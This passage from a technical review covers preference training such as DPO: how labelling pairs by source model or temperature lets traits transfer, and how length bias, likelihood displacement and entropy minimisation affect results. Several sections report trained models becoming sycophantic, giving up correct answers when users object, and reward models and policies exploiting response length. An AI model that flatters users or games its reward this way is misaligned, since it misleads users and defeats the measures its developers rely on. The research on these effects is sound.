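| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 4.66 | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 10.88 | 13.61 | 14.94 |

The reward model ranked Gemma's response higher in about 70% of the pairs, so the two datasets disagree on only about 30%. That difference turned a gain of 6 points on AlpacaEval into a loss of 4. When Mistral's response wins, training on that pair discourages the habits that distinguish Gemma's responses. Source labels provide no such pairs because Gemma's response always wins. For example, Gemma's responses had more emojis than Mistral's, and the model used more emojis in its own answers after training.

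Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between each trained model's answers and the original model's. After training on the reward model's labels, 34% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, compared with 23% after training on source labels. In the training pairs, the two figures were much closer, at 40% and 36%.

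Across both models and all four measures, the reward model's labels did better than source labels in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on Arena-Hard, where source labels produced a larger gain. With Llama-2-7B, source labels slightly raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score, from 12.57 to 13.26, but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 8.90 to 6.68.

### A trait that readers cannot find in the data

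A source can also pass on traits that, unlike emojis, aren't visible in its responses. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how readily a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, they added one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

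OLMo-3-7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. In nearly half of its DPO data, Qwen3-32B had written the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping their labels gave 0.6%. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase seen with the full dataset.

Very few examples in the dataset show a model giving in to a user. Only 4% of the examples contain more than one turn, and only 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance slightly less often in chosen responses (5.9%) than in rejected ones (6.4%). When tested directly, however, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

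Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with the density ratio. They expect the rate at which the trained model gives in to follow ln(s_c / s_r), where s_c and s_r are the rates for the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. They trained 15 models on data from different pairs of generators, and this quantity accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. Larger models in the study were often both more capable and more sycophantic, so some of that correlation may reflect size. The drop to 0.6% with swapped labels is better evidence that the contrast between the two sources matters.

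Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how closely the difference between its responses, measured in the model's internal activity, matched the change DPO caused. Filtering out the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy. It took at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to reach the full dataset's level of sycophancy, which suggests that each pair carries a little of the signal. SFT on the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that contrast good and bad responses, including KTO and IPO, increased it at least as much as DPO.

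A model probably gives in to users about as often at T = 0.3 as at T = 0.9. If so, the log ratio is close to zero, and temperature labels would transfer little sycophancy. Traits that depend heavily on temperature are more likely to transfer. In Roig's tests with long documents, for example, Llama 3.1 8B was seven times as likely to generate text without stopping at T = 0 as at T = 1. That is a log ratio of 1.9, compared with 3.1 for sycophancy in the two Qwen models. If other traits follow the same rule, always choosing the colder response could make endless repetition more common.

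### Why do the results conflict?

The size of the quality gap explains part of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average rating gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that training lowered the probability of rejected responses that were better than Tülu's own.

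The same problem may have affected Curci and colleagues' results. OLMo2-1B-SFT improved slightly in both versions that used the weak Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected model. Its three losses all came with rejected models that clearly outperform it, at least on GSM8K. But Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, getting worse with both Qwen pairs and improving most when the rejected model was the much stronger Gemma2-9B. So the quality of the rejected responses doesn't fully explain the results.

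Temperature pairs sampled from the model in training avoid this danger, since their rejected responses are about as good as what the model already writes. Their weakness is the small quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Nobody has measured the gap between T = 0.3 and T = 0.9 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, but an accuracy difference of about 2 points, as in Roig's tests, makes it unlikely to approach 0.55. Sampling the rejected response at T = 1.5 could easily produce a larger gap than that for some models, mostly because the rejected text becomes incoherent.

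A large style gap can spoil pairs even when the responses differ in quality. When Geng and colleagues relabelled their best dataset with GPT-4o, it picked the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, and the benchmark average fell only from 63.4 to 62.9. Both of their generators belonged to the Qwen family. In *DCRM*, the generators came from different companies, the reward model's labels matched the source-based labels less often, and the choice of label mattered far more. But models from the same family can also differ in style. Curci and colleagues paired models within families too, and could still tell some of them apart by formatting.

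Training settings may have contributed too. Curci and colleagues found that learning rates suited to the judged data often caused severe losses on source-labelled pairs, so they tried lower rates to make the comparison fairer. A model that fits an easy label quickly has more training time left to exaggerate it, as the experiment with bold headings showed.

The same dataset can look better or worse depending on the evaluation. Huang and Goyal found that source labels improved or worsened Llama-3.2-1B depending on the chat benchmark. Geng and colleagues found that size labels and GPT-4o labels work about equally well, except on AlpacaEval 2. Curci and colleagues report that OLMo 3's developers used source-labelled and judged pairs together and found that they complemented each other. The source-labelled pairs also made the model far more likely to abandon correct answers when a user argued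 with it, which a test without such arguments would miss.

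## Is the model learning length?

Length is the easiest difference between two responses to measure, and preference training often exaggerates it. When the two responses are sampled at different temperatures, however, it isn't obvious in advance which will be longer.

### How temperature changes length

A model finishes a response by sampling an end-of-text token. Temperature changes the probability of that token as it does any other, and the effect depends on how probable the alternatives are.

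Suppose a model can stop only at the end of a sentence, and the end-of-text token always has probability 0.2 there at T = 1. The average response is then five sentences long. The table shows the average length in sentences at other temperatures, for two ways of dividing the remaining 0.8 among the other tokens.

| Ways to continue | T = 0.3 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One token with probability 0.8 | 103 | 5.7 |
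| Sixteen tokens with probability 0.05 each | 1.2 | 4.4 |

In the first case, continuing is four times as likely as stopping at T = 1 and about 100 times as likely at T = 0.3, so the colder response continues. In the second case, the end-of-text token is four times as likely as any single alternative, so a low temperature favours stopping even though the model would usually continue at T = 1.

Length would be a strong clue to the temperature in both cases. Always guessing that the longer response came from T = 0.3 would be right about 95% of the time in the first case, and always guessing the shorter one would be right about 86% of the time in the second. Because the length gap can run in either direction, developers have to measure it for each model and type of prompt.

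Truncation can make the first case more extreme. If software applies a top-p of 0.95 after temperature, the model can still either continue or stop at T = 0.9. At T = 0.3, continuing has a probability of 99%, so top-p removes the end-of-text token and the response never stops by itself.

Repetitive loops also lengthen some low-temperature responses, as in Roig's tests with long documents. La Rosa's fragile models often failed to finish at T = 1.3. A token limit, such as the 1,024 tokens in NVIDIA's recipe, cuts off both kinds of response. This shrinks the measured gap in length, but it leaves responses without an ending, which the model can also learn from.

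### Why DPO is sensitive to length

DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, and software computes these by summing log-probabilities over the tokens, as Lambert notes. Let s_c be the sum of log(π/π₀) over the tokens of the chosen response, and s_r the same sum for the rejected one. The margin inside the loss is

β(s_c − s_r)

If the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.02, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. The model appears to prefer the chosen response, although the change per token is the same in both. If the lengths were swapped, the margin would be −0.2.

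Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. They add that the longer chosen responses contribute more to the gradient, which makes the model verbose.

The formula alone doesn't determine whether the model is learning length. A longer response adds more terms to the gradient, but a larger margin reduces the pair's weight in the next step. If training lowers the average token's probability in both responses, as DPO often does, a longer chosen response makes the margin smaller rather than larger.

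Their experiment is more convincing. They selected two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each subset and on the full dataset, once with DPO and once with SamPO, their corrected loss. The model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before training, and the table shows its average after each run.

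| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Most of DPO's collapse on the second subset came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO avoided the collapse with the same responses and labels, so much of the damage must have come from how DPO adds up the tokens. If colder responses are usually shorter, as they were in the case with sixteen continuations, temperature-labelled pairs would resemble this harmful subset.

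### Early evidence of length exploitation

Researchers first studied the problem in the older procedure that combines a reward model with reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to Llama-7B models on three datasets. They grouped responses by length in 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They then repeated the training with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning.

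| Dataset | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (web questions) | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The length reward did almost exactly as well as the learned reward. But picking the longest of eight samples from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than the ones from length-trained models. Training for length must have improved the text in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the original model ruled out padding and repetition, which left more descriptive writing as a way to reach the target length.

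"A Long Way to Go" also tested balancing the data, so that the chosen response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

RLCD is the dataset most like temperature-labelled pairs, because the prompt that produced each response determines its label and nobody compares the two texts. One dataset is weak evidence, but it suggests that balancing lengths may not stop a model from learning length when labels depend on how responses were generated.

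Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same problem in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After training, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β led to longer answers.

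A gap of 4 tokens is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 74 in the dialogue data, so length can barely have predicted the labels. Yet the models widened the gap far beyond anything in the training pairs, much as Geng and colleagues' model turned a difference of one heading into 81 headings.

The implicit reward had almost no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers. A developer who checked for length bias only in the training pairs would have missed it.

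### Do judges and reward models prefer longer responses?

In judged pairs, length can also influence the label directly. If temperature changes length and the judge favours longer responses, the labels will correlate with temperature even when the order of the responses is shuffled. *RRM* (2024), a paper on training more robust reward models, reports that the chosen responses are longer on average in three public preference datasets, SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

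In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked whether judges reward length itself or the information that comes with it. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions normally, concisely and in detail, then had it compare the answers. Against the normal answers, the detailed ones won 65.8% of the time and the concise ones won only 16.0% of the time. Ten reward models all gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest.

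Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mainly by adding information. Repeating a normal answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, and prompting for long answers full of loosely related detail also did worse than the normal prompt. Human raters largely agreed with the judge, preferring the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. Some of what people call length bias is therefore a reasonable preference for more informative answers.

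*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) separates the effect of length from that of content by changing a response's length while keeping its meaning. The researchers used a reward model to score 49,861 pairs in which the preferred response was longer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote shorter or longer versions of the responses, for example by removing or adding filler. For 47.4% of the pairs, the reward model reversed its preference in more than half of the comparisons that used these versions. The researchers had selected pairs where length bias was likely, so this figure doesn't describe preference data in general.

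The reward model was retrained on the cases where its preference had flipped and on pairs of responses with equal length but different content. Its accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on human comparisons where people had preferred a clearly shorter response. Retraining had therefore removed a strong bias towards length, but the model still did no better than chance on these comparisons.

The benefit was clearer when they used the reward model to train a language model. Responses were 45% shorter on average than with the original reward model, and the win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, or from 19.0% to 37.2% after correcting for length. An earlier method, ODIN, produced responses of similar length but won only 11.3% of comparisons, or 12.2% after the correction, so shorter responses alone can't explain the improvement.

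Rewriting responses also reduces other biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) added an unwanted trait to rejected responses and trained reward models to prefer the original chosen ones. This reduced all five biases tested, including length, and reduced the biases toward jargon and vagueness the most.

Two other approaches change the reward model itself. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty during training, and increasing it makes the model rank shorter responses higher. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small additional model to learn how reward varies with length, because the relationship may not be linear. When the corrected reward model labelled DPO pairs, the length gap between chosen and rejected responses was noticeably smaller than with other methods.

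### Changing the loss

Developers can also keep the labels and change how DPO computes the margin. In the formulas below, c and r are the chosen and rejected responses, and n_c and n_r are their lengths in tokens.

| Loss | Margin inside the logistic function |
|---|---|
| DPO | β(s_c − s_r) |
| DPO with a length penalty | β(s_c − s_r) + α(n_c − n_r) |
| Length-normalised DPO | β(s_c / n_c − s_r / n_r) |
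| SimPO | β(log π(c) / n_c − log π(r) / n_r) − γ |
| SamPO | β(s_c − s_r), with each sum over min(n_c, n_r) random tokens |

Park and colleagues penalize length by adding α to the margin for each extra token in the chosen response. When the chosen response is longer, this term accounts for part of the label, so the model has less to learn from the pair. In the earlier example with 200 and 100 tokens, α = 0.01 raises the margin from 0.2 to 1.2 and roughly halves the pair's influence on the next step. If the shorter response is chosen instead, the margin falls to −1.2 and the pair has over three times as much influence as when the longer one is chosen.

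At the optimum, the penalty multiplies a response's probability, before rescaling, by e^(−αn/β), where n is the response's length in tokens. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, ten extra tokens reduce the probability to 37% of what it would otherwise be. Park and colleagues found that the penalty kept answers close to their original length. The penalised models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of the same average length.

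The penalty always favours shorter responses, so adding it to temperature-labelled pairs would strengthen the confound if the colder responses are already shorter. To counteract the confound, α would have to be negative. The penalty also doesn't remove any other shortcut, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a feature that developers can specify in advance.

**Length-normalised DPO** divides each sum by the number of tokens, which removes the advantage of having more of them. In the example, both averages are 0.02 and the margin is 0. But the labels stay the same, so if longer responses are chosen more often, length still predicts the label. An ideal learner would match those odds under this loss too, but to get the same score for a response of n tokens, it would need a change in log-probability n times as large as without normalisation.

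**SimPO** also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin γ. According to *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), SimPO weights each response's update by one over its length, whereas DPO weights both equally. An imbalance therefore remains, but it now favours the tokens of the shorter response. Each token in a 100-token response gets twice the weight of a token in a 200-token response.

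SimPO has a further drawback for temperature pairs. It scores a response by its average log-probability, the property that low temperature raises most directly. In the earlier three-token example, this average is about −0.58 for text sampled at T = 0.3 and −0.86 for text sampled at T = 0.9. DPO starts every pair at a margin of 0, but SimPO has no reference model, so the colder response would start ahead in most pairs, and training would widen that lead until it passed γ.

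SamPO draws equal numbers of tokens at random from both responses and sums over only those. If the responses have 200 and 100 tokens, it uses 100 from each, so the example's margin is again 0. On average, the SamPO margin equals the length-normalised DPO margin multiplied by the length of the shorter response. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because averaging hides the variation between tokens. Like averaging, sampling removes the effect of the token count on the margin but leaves any link between length and the label.

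They tested these losses on two models with UltraFeedback. The table shows average response length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Their averaged version of DPO also multiplies the margin by the mean length of the two responses.

| Training | Tülu 2 13B: length | Tülu 2 13B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: length | Llama 3 8B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
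| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| Averaged DPO | 283 | 14.5% | – | – |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |

DPO lengthened Tülu's responses by 42% but left Llama's unchanged. Lu and colleagues think Llama's extensive earlier training, which included DPO, made its response length more stable. Even SamPO lengthened Tülu's responses by 29%, as one would expect if the labels still favoured longer text.

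The ranking of the methods is less certain because Lu and colleagues kept almost all training settings the same for each model, so a loss that needs different settings would do badly. A public SimPO version of the same Llama model, trained on augmented data, reached 43.4% but did worse on other benchmarks.

Correcting for length can also make answers too short. In tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. In one case, the preferred response offered to provide some links and SimPO's answer was just "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the original model's 79% of the time, so a judge that generally favors long answers may not catch a model that has become too brief.

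*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces how much a response's verbosity affects its likelihood in the loss. It reports better performance and outputs 10% to 40% shorter than those of existing methods.

### Length-controlled win rates

Correcting the evaluation does not change what a model learns, but it can show whether a higher score comes from longer answers. A length-controlled win rate comes from a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the models being compared and the difference in length between their answers. In simplified form,

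P(win) = σ(a + b · d)

where d measures the difference in length, b is the effect of length on the judge and a is everything else. The corrected win rate drops the length term and uses σ(a).

This removes any value that comes with length, including useful information. Hu and colleagues compared the metric with human ratings of GPT-4 answers that were concise, detailed, or written in response to a prompt asking for relevant, logical detail. Each win rate is against GPT-4's normal answers.

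| Answers | Human raters | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Relevant, logical detail | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was closer to the human raters in all three cases. These cases are unusual because the prompts changed length and information together, and the human raters may have had their own length bias. Still, a drop in a length-controlled score doesn't prove that the extra text was padding.

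Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They used this method to evaluate Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which made the models' responses 39% to 45% longer.

| Model size | Gain in win rate, usual reference | Gain in win rate, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

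Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained after matching for length, so these models had learned more than length. The percentages are rough because the matched references were also easier to beat. Even at matched length, a response can still win because of any other feature the judge favors, such as confident wording.

### Equal lengths leave other clues

Curci and colleagues measured response length in their source-labelled datasets. The table shows the share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer and the median length difference in characters.

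| Chosen | Rejected | Chosen response longer | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judged data (many models) | Many models | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 43.8% | −8 |

In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, a model could fit most of the labels by preferring longer text. In the OLMo pairs, length barely predicted the labels, yet training on them still worked much less well than training on the judged data. Curci and colleagues used length-normalised DPO throughout, so neither a length gap nor the summing of tokens can explain the poor OLMo results. They also discarded truncated responses, so the model couldn't have used runaway text to tell the responses apart. Formatting alone was still enough to identify the source of many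 responses.

The same limitation would apply to temperature-labelled pairs, because token choice can reveal the temperature even when both texts are the same length.

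## Does the trained model simply become more certain, and is that useful?

In theory, training on one-token responses labelled by temperature makes the model behave like the reference model sampled at a lower temperature, and at β = 0.1 the result is almost greedy. In practice, DPO can change a large model much less than that, and it can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Even when a model does become more certain, the benefit depends on how often its most likely answer is right and how many attempts it gets.

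### How far do trained models move?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, recorded the probabilities of training responses before and after DPO. They had Baichuan2-33B answer each maths problem eight times and used GPT-4 to pick the best and worst as the chosen and rejected answers. After one pass through the data at β = 0.1, the average log-probability per token fell from −0.360 (a probability of about 70% per token) to −0.363 in the chosen answers, and from −0.363 to −0.367 in the rejected ones.

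A nearly greedy model would look very different. In the three-token example, tokens sampled at T = 1 have an average log-probability of −0.9. The optimum for temperature-labelled pairs at β = 0.1 lowers this to about −9, because it almost rules out the second and third tokens, which make up 40% of the sample. Yan and colleagues used a judge's labels, so their results don't test the temperature formula. But they show how little one pass of DPO can change a large model.

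A small fall in both numbers is not by itself a sign of damage. A model's ordinary T = 1 samples have the highest average log-probability under the model that produced them, so any change to its probabilities, whether sharpening or flattening, lowers that average. This is only roughly true here because the answers were picked as the best and worst of eight.

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can narrow a model's output much more visibly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on maths problems. The average number of different openings among 16 responses to a problem fell from 15.6 to 3.2, and the trained model consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". This doesn't necessarily mean that its solutions became less varied, as the share of competition problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts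 rose from 30% to 40%.

### Why can the chosen response lose probability?

During DPO, the chosen response's probability can fall, which researchers call likelihood displacement. This can happen whenever the rejected response's probability falls further. Since probabilities sum to 1, the probability these two responses lose goes to other responses.

Yan and colleagues attribute displacement to the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's probability. The gradient for the rejected response is π(chosen)/π(rejected) times the gradient for the chosen one. If β = 0.1 and the rejected response is already very unlikely, a further thousandfold drop in its probability makes its gradient about 500 times as large and halves the gradient for the chosen response. On this account, training gradually stops promoting chosen responses and only suppresses rejected ones.

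They illustrated this with a small network that had four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it, while two responses absent from the training data gained probability. This network was trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, whereas a language model is usually trained on each pair once or a few times.

The gradient argument also depends on measuring changes in probability rather than log-probability. DPO's gradient gives equal and opposite weights to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and the imbalance disappears when Yan and colleagues calculate gradients for individual tokens.

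Chen, Wu and colleagues offer an explanation that avoids this problem. Both responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes the rejected response less likely can drag the chosen one down too. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. After a small DPO step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

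chosen: |g_c|² − ρ|g_c||g_r|

rejected: ρ|g_c||g_r| − |g_r|²

In the usual case, where ρ is positive, the chosen response holds steady or gains while the rejected one holds steady or loses if

ρ ≤ |g_r| / |g_c| ≤ 1/ρ

With ρ = 0.5, neither gradient may be more than twice as long as the other. If g_r is three times as long as g_c, both responses lose probability. The closer the two gradients are in direction, the narrower the allowed range of length ratios becomes.

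The proposed remedy, reward calibration, weights the two pushes differently, setting the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected one's to |g_r| / |g_c|. In the formulas, these weights make the first change positive and the second negative for any ρ between 0 and 1. In practice, the method estimates the lengths from the last layer and averages them over recent steps, so it doesn't guarantee these signs for every pair.

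The effect on benchmark scores is harder to judge. Calibration raised the average for Mistral-7B trained with DPO from 24.3 to 36.4, but largely, it seems, because the uncalibrated run had failed. The uncalibrated model scored only 22.7% on ARC, a science test with mostly four-option questions, which is about what guessing would score. Models trained with most of the other loss functions averaged about 36 without calibration. With Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had worked normally, calibration raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3.

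### When the rejected text is improbable

High-temperature text can make displacement more likely because improbable tokens have larger gradients. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Rejected responses full of unlikely tokens therefore tend to lengthen g_r. But garbled text may have little in common with the chosen response, which lowers ρ and allows g_r to be longer before the chosen response loses probability. If g_r is three times as long as g_c, the chosen response loses probability at ρ = 0.5 and gains it at ρ = 0.2, so developers would have to measure which effect is stronger.

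Training against an unlikely token also makes the model favor the most likely of the other tokens more strongly. With softmax, a step against one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. In the three-token example, a step of size 1 against the third token changes the probabilities from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to about (0.71, 0.26, 0.03). The first token goes from being twice as likely as the second to being 2.7 times as likely, although the training example involved neither of them.

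The softmax calculation suggests that, within a given context, the displaced probability goes mostly to tokens the model already favoured, whereas Yan and colleagues expect it to scatter randomly over unseen responses. But in a rejected response sampled at T = 1.5, many contexts may already contain nonsense. DPO can then reduce the loss by making nonsense less likely after other nonsense, which does little for the readable text the model normally writes.

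Their comparison of four data sources includes a similar case, in which the rejected answers came from a weaker Qwen model and were improbable under Baichuan2-33B. The table gives average log-probabilities per token before and after DPO, and the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on two maths tests.

| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
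|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Textbook-style solutions | Baichuan | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan | Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Textbook-style solutions | Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

With Baichuan's answers chosen over Qwen's, the rejected answers lost 0.313 per token and the chosen ones gained 0.002, so about 99% of the wider gap came from making the rejected answers less likely. The model still got worse on SuperCLUE-Math, which was not part of its training data. A smaller 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs got worse on both tests, although its chosen answers became clearly more likely. Checking that chosen responses keep their probability is therefore not enough to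 show that training went well. The chosen and rejected answers also came from different models, so the decline may have come from learning to tell Qwen's style from Baichuan's.

Displacement can even occur at the exact optimum for temperature-labelled pairs. In the three-token example, with responses sampled at T = 0.3 and T = 0.9, the averages are:

| Model | Log-probability of chosen tokens | Log-probability of rejected tokens |
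|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.58 | −0.86 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | −0.32 | −1.24 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | −1.55 | −8.21 |

At β = 0.1, the average log-probability of the chosen tokens falls because 9% of those sampled at T = 0.3 are the second-most-likely token. The optimum lowers that token's log-probability from −1.2 to −16, which outweighs the gain for the most likely token. Here the lower average means that the model has become much colder than the text it learned from, and no probability has moved to strange, unseen responses.

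### Can certainty alone raise scores?

Papers report higher scores from several methods that deliberately sharpen a model without using preference data or correct answers. These methods rely on the model's likely answers being right more often than its unlikely ones.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat a response's log-probability under the original model as its reward. When they add the usual penalty for moving away from that model, the optimum is

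π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

For one-token responses, training on temperature-labelled pairs does simply make the model more certain when the chosen responses come from T = 0.5 and the rejected ones from T = 1. Huang and colleagues, however, apply the reward to the probability of the whole response, which makes a large difference for longer text.

In one experiment, the model was fine-tuned on the most likely of 50 responses sampled per prompt at T = 1. The trained model, sampled at T = 1, was then compared with greedy decoding of the original. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy was higher by 19% in relative terms on MATH, 12% on logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6 points.

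Training therefore gave these models gains that greedy decoding had not. The reported gains are probably somewhat high, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run. Selecting by likelihood also sometimes hurt performance. Short responses have higher total log-probabilities, so picking the likeliest of many could favour answers that left out the reasoning.

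*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of reducing entropy directly. They fine-tuned a model to lower the entropy of its next-token probabilities on its own responses, used low entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and adjusted the token scores during decoding without training. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reinforcement learning version did about as well as or better than standard methods that used 60,000 labelled examples.

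They used a validation set to decide when to stop training. Without one, rewarding certainty could push the model until it always gives the same answer. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B on maths, and there were none on a task about individual people's values, where a confident answer isn't necessarily a good one.

Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining, which would make its confidence unusually reliable. To address this, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* tests a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers pretrained from scratch on data cleared of test problems. About ten training steps on a single unlabelled example still improved its maths, logic and coding. Such brief training can hardly have taught the model new mathematics, so the gain must come mostly from how it uses what it learned in pretraining.

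Certainty about an answer also differs from certainty about its wording. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimises semantic entropy, which measures how spread out a model's responses are across different meanings. Without using labels, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on maths tests from 33.7% to 51.6%. Under this measure, two differently worded solutions with the same result count as agreement, whereas a temperature label favours the more predictable wording even when the answers match.

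### Does sharpening beat a lower temperature?

Many of these gains over ordinary sampling are large, but a developer could get some of them by changing one setting. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) makes this comparison directly. Its method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power. It repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point onward and uses the model's own likelihoods to decide whether to keep the new version. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, including a version trained on maths with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

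| Method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval, code (%) | GPQA, science (%) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |

A low temperature alone gave 54% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 and 84% on code, but it made this model worse on open-ended chat. Power sampling did better than low temperature on all four tests, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

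Power sampling does better because it accounts for what can follow each token. In the earlier example, a response begins with A or B with equal probability, and only B has more than one possible continuation, so the most likely whole response begins with A. Power sampling chooses A 88% of the time, while low-temperature sampling chooses it half the time. An ideal learner trained on temperature-labelled pairs at β = 0.1 almost always chooses B. Power sampling's success is therefore poor evidence that training on temperature pairs would work.

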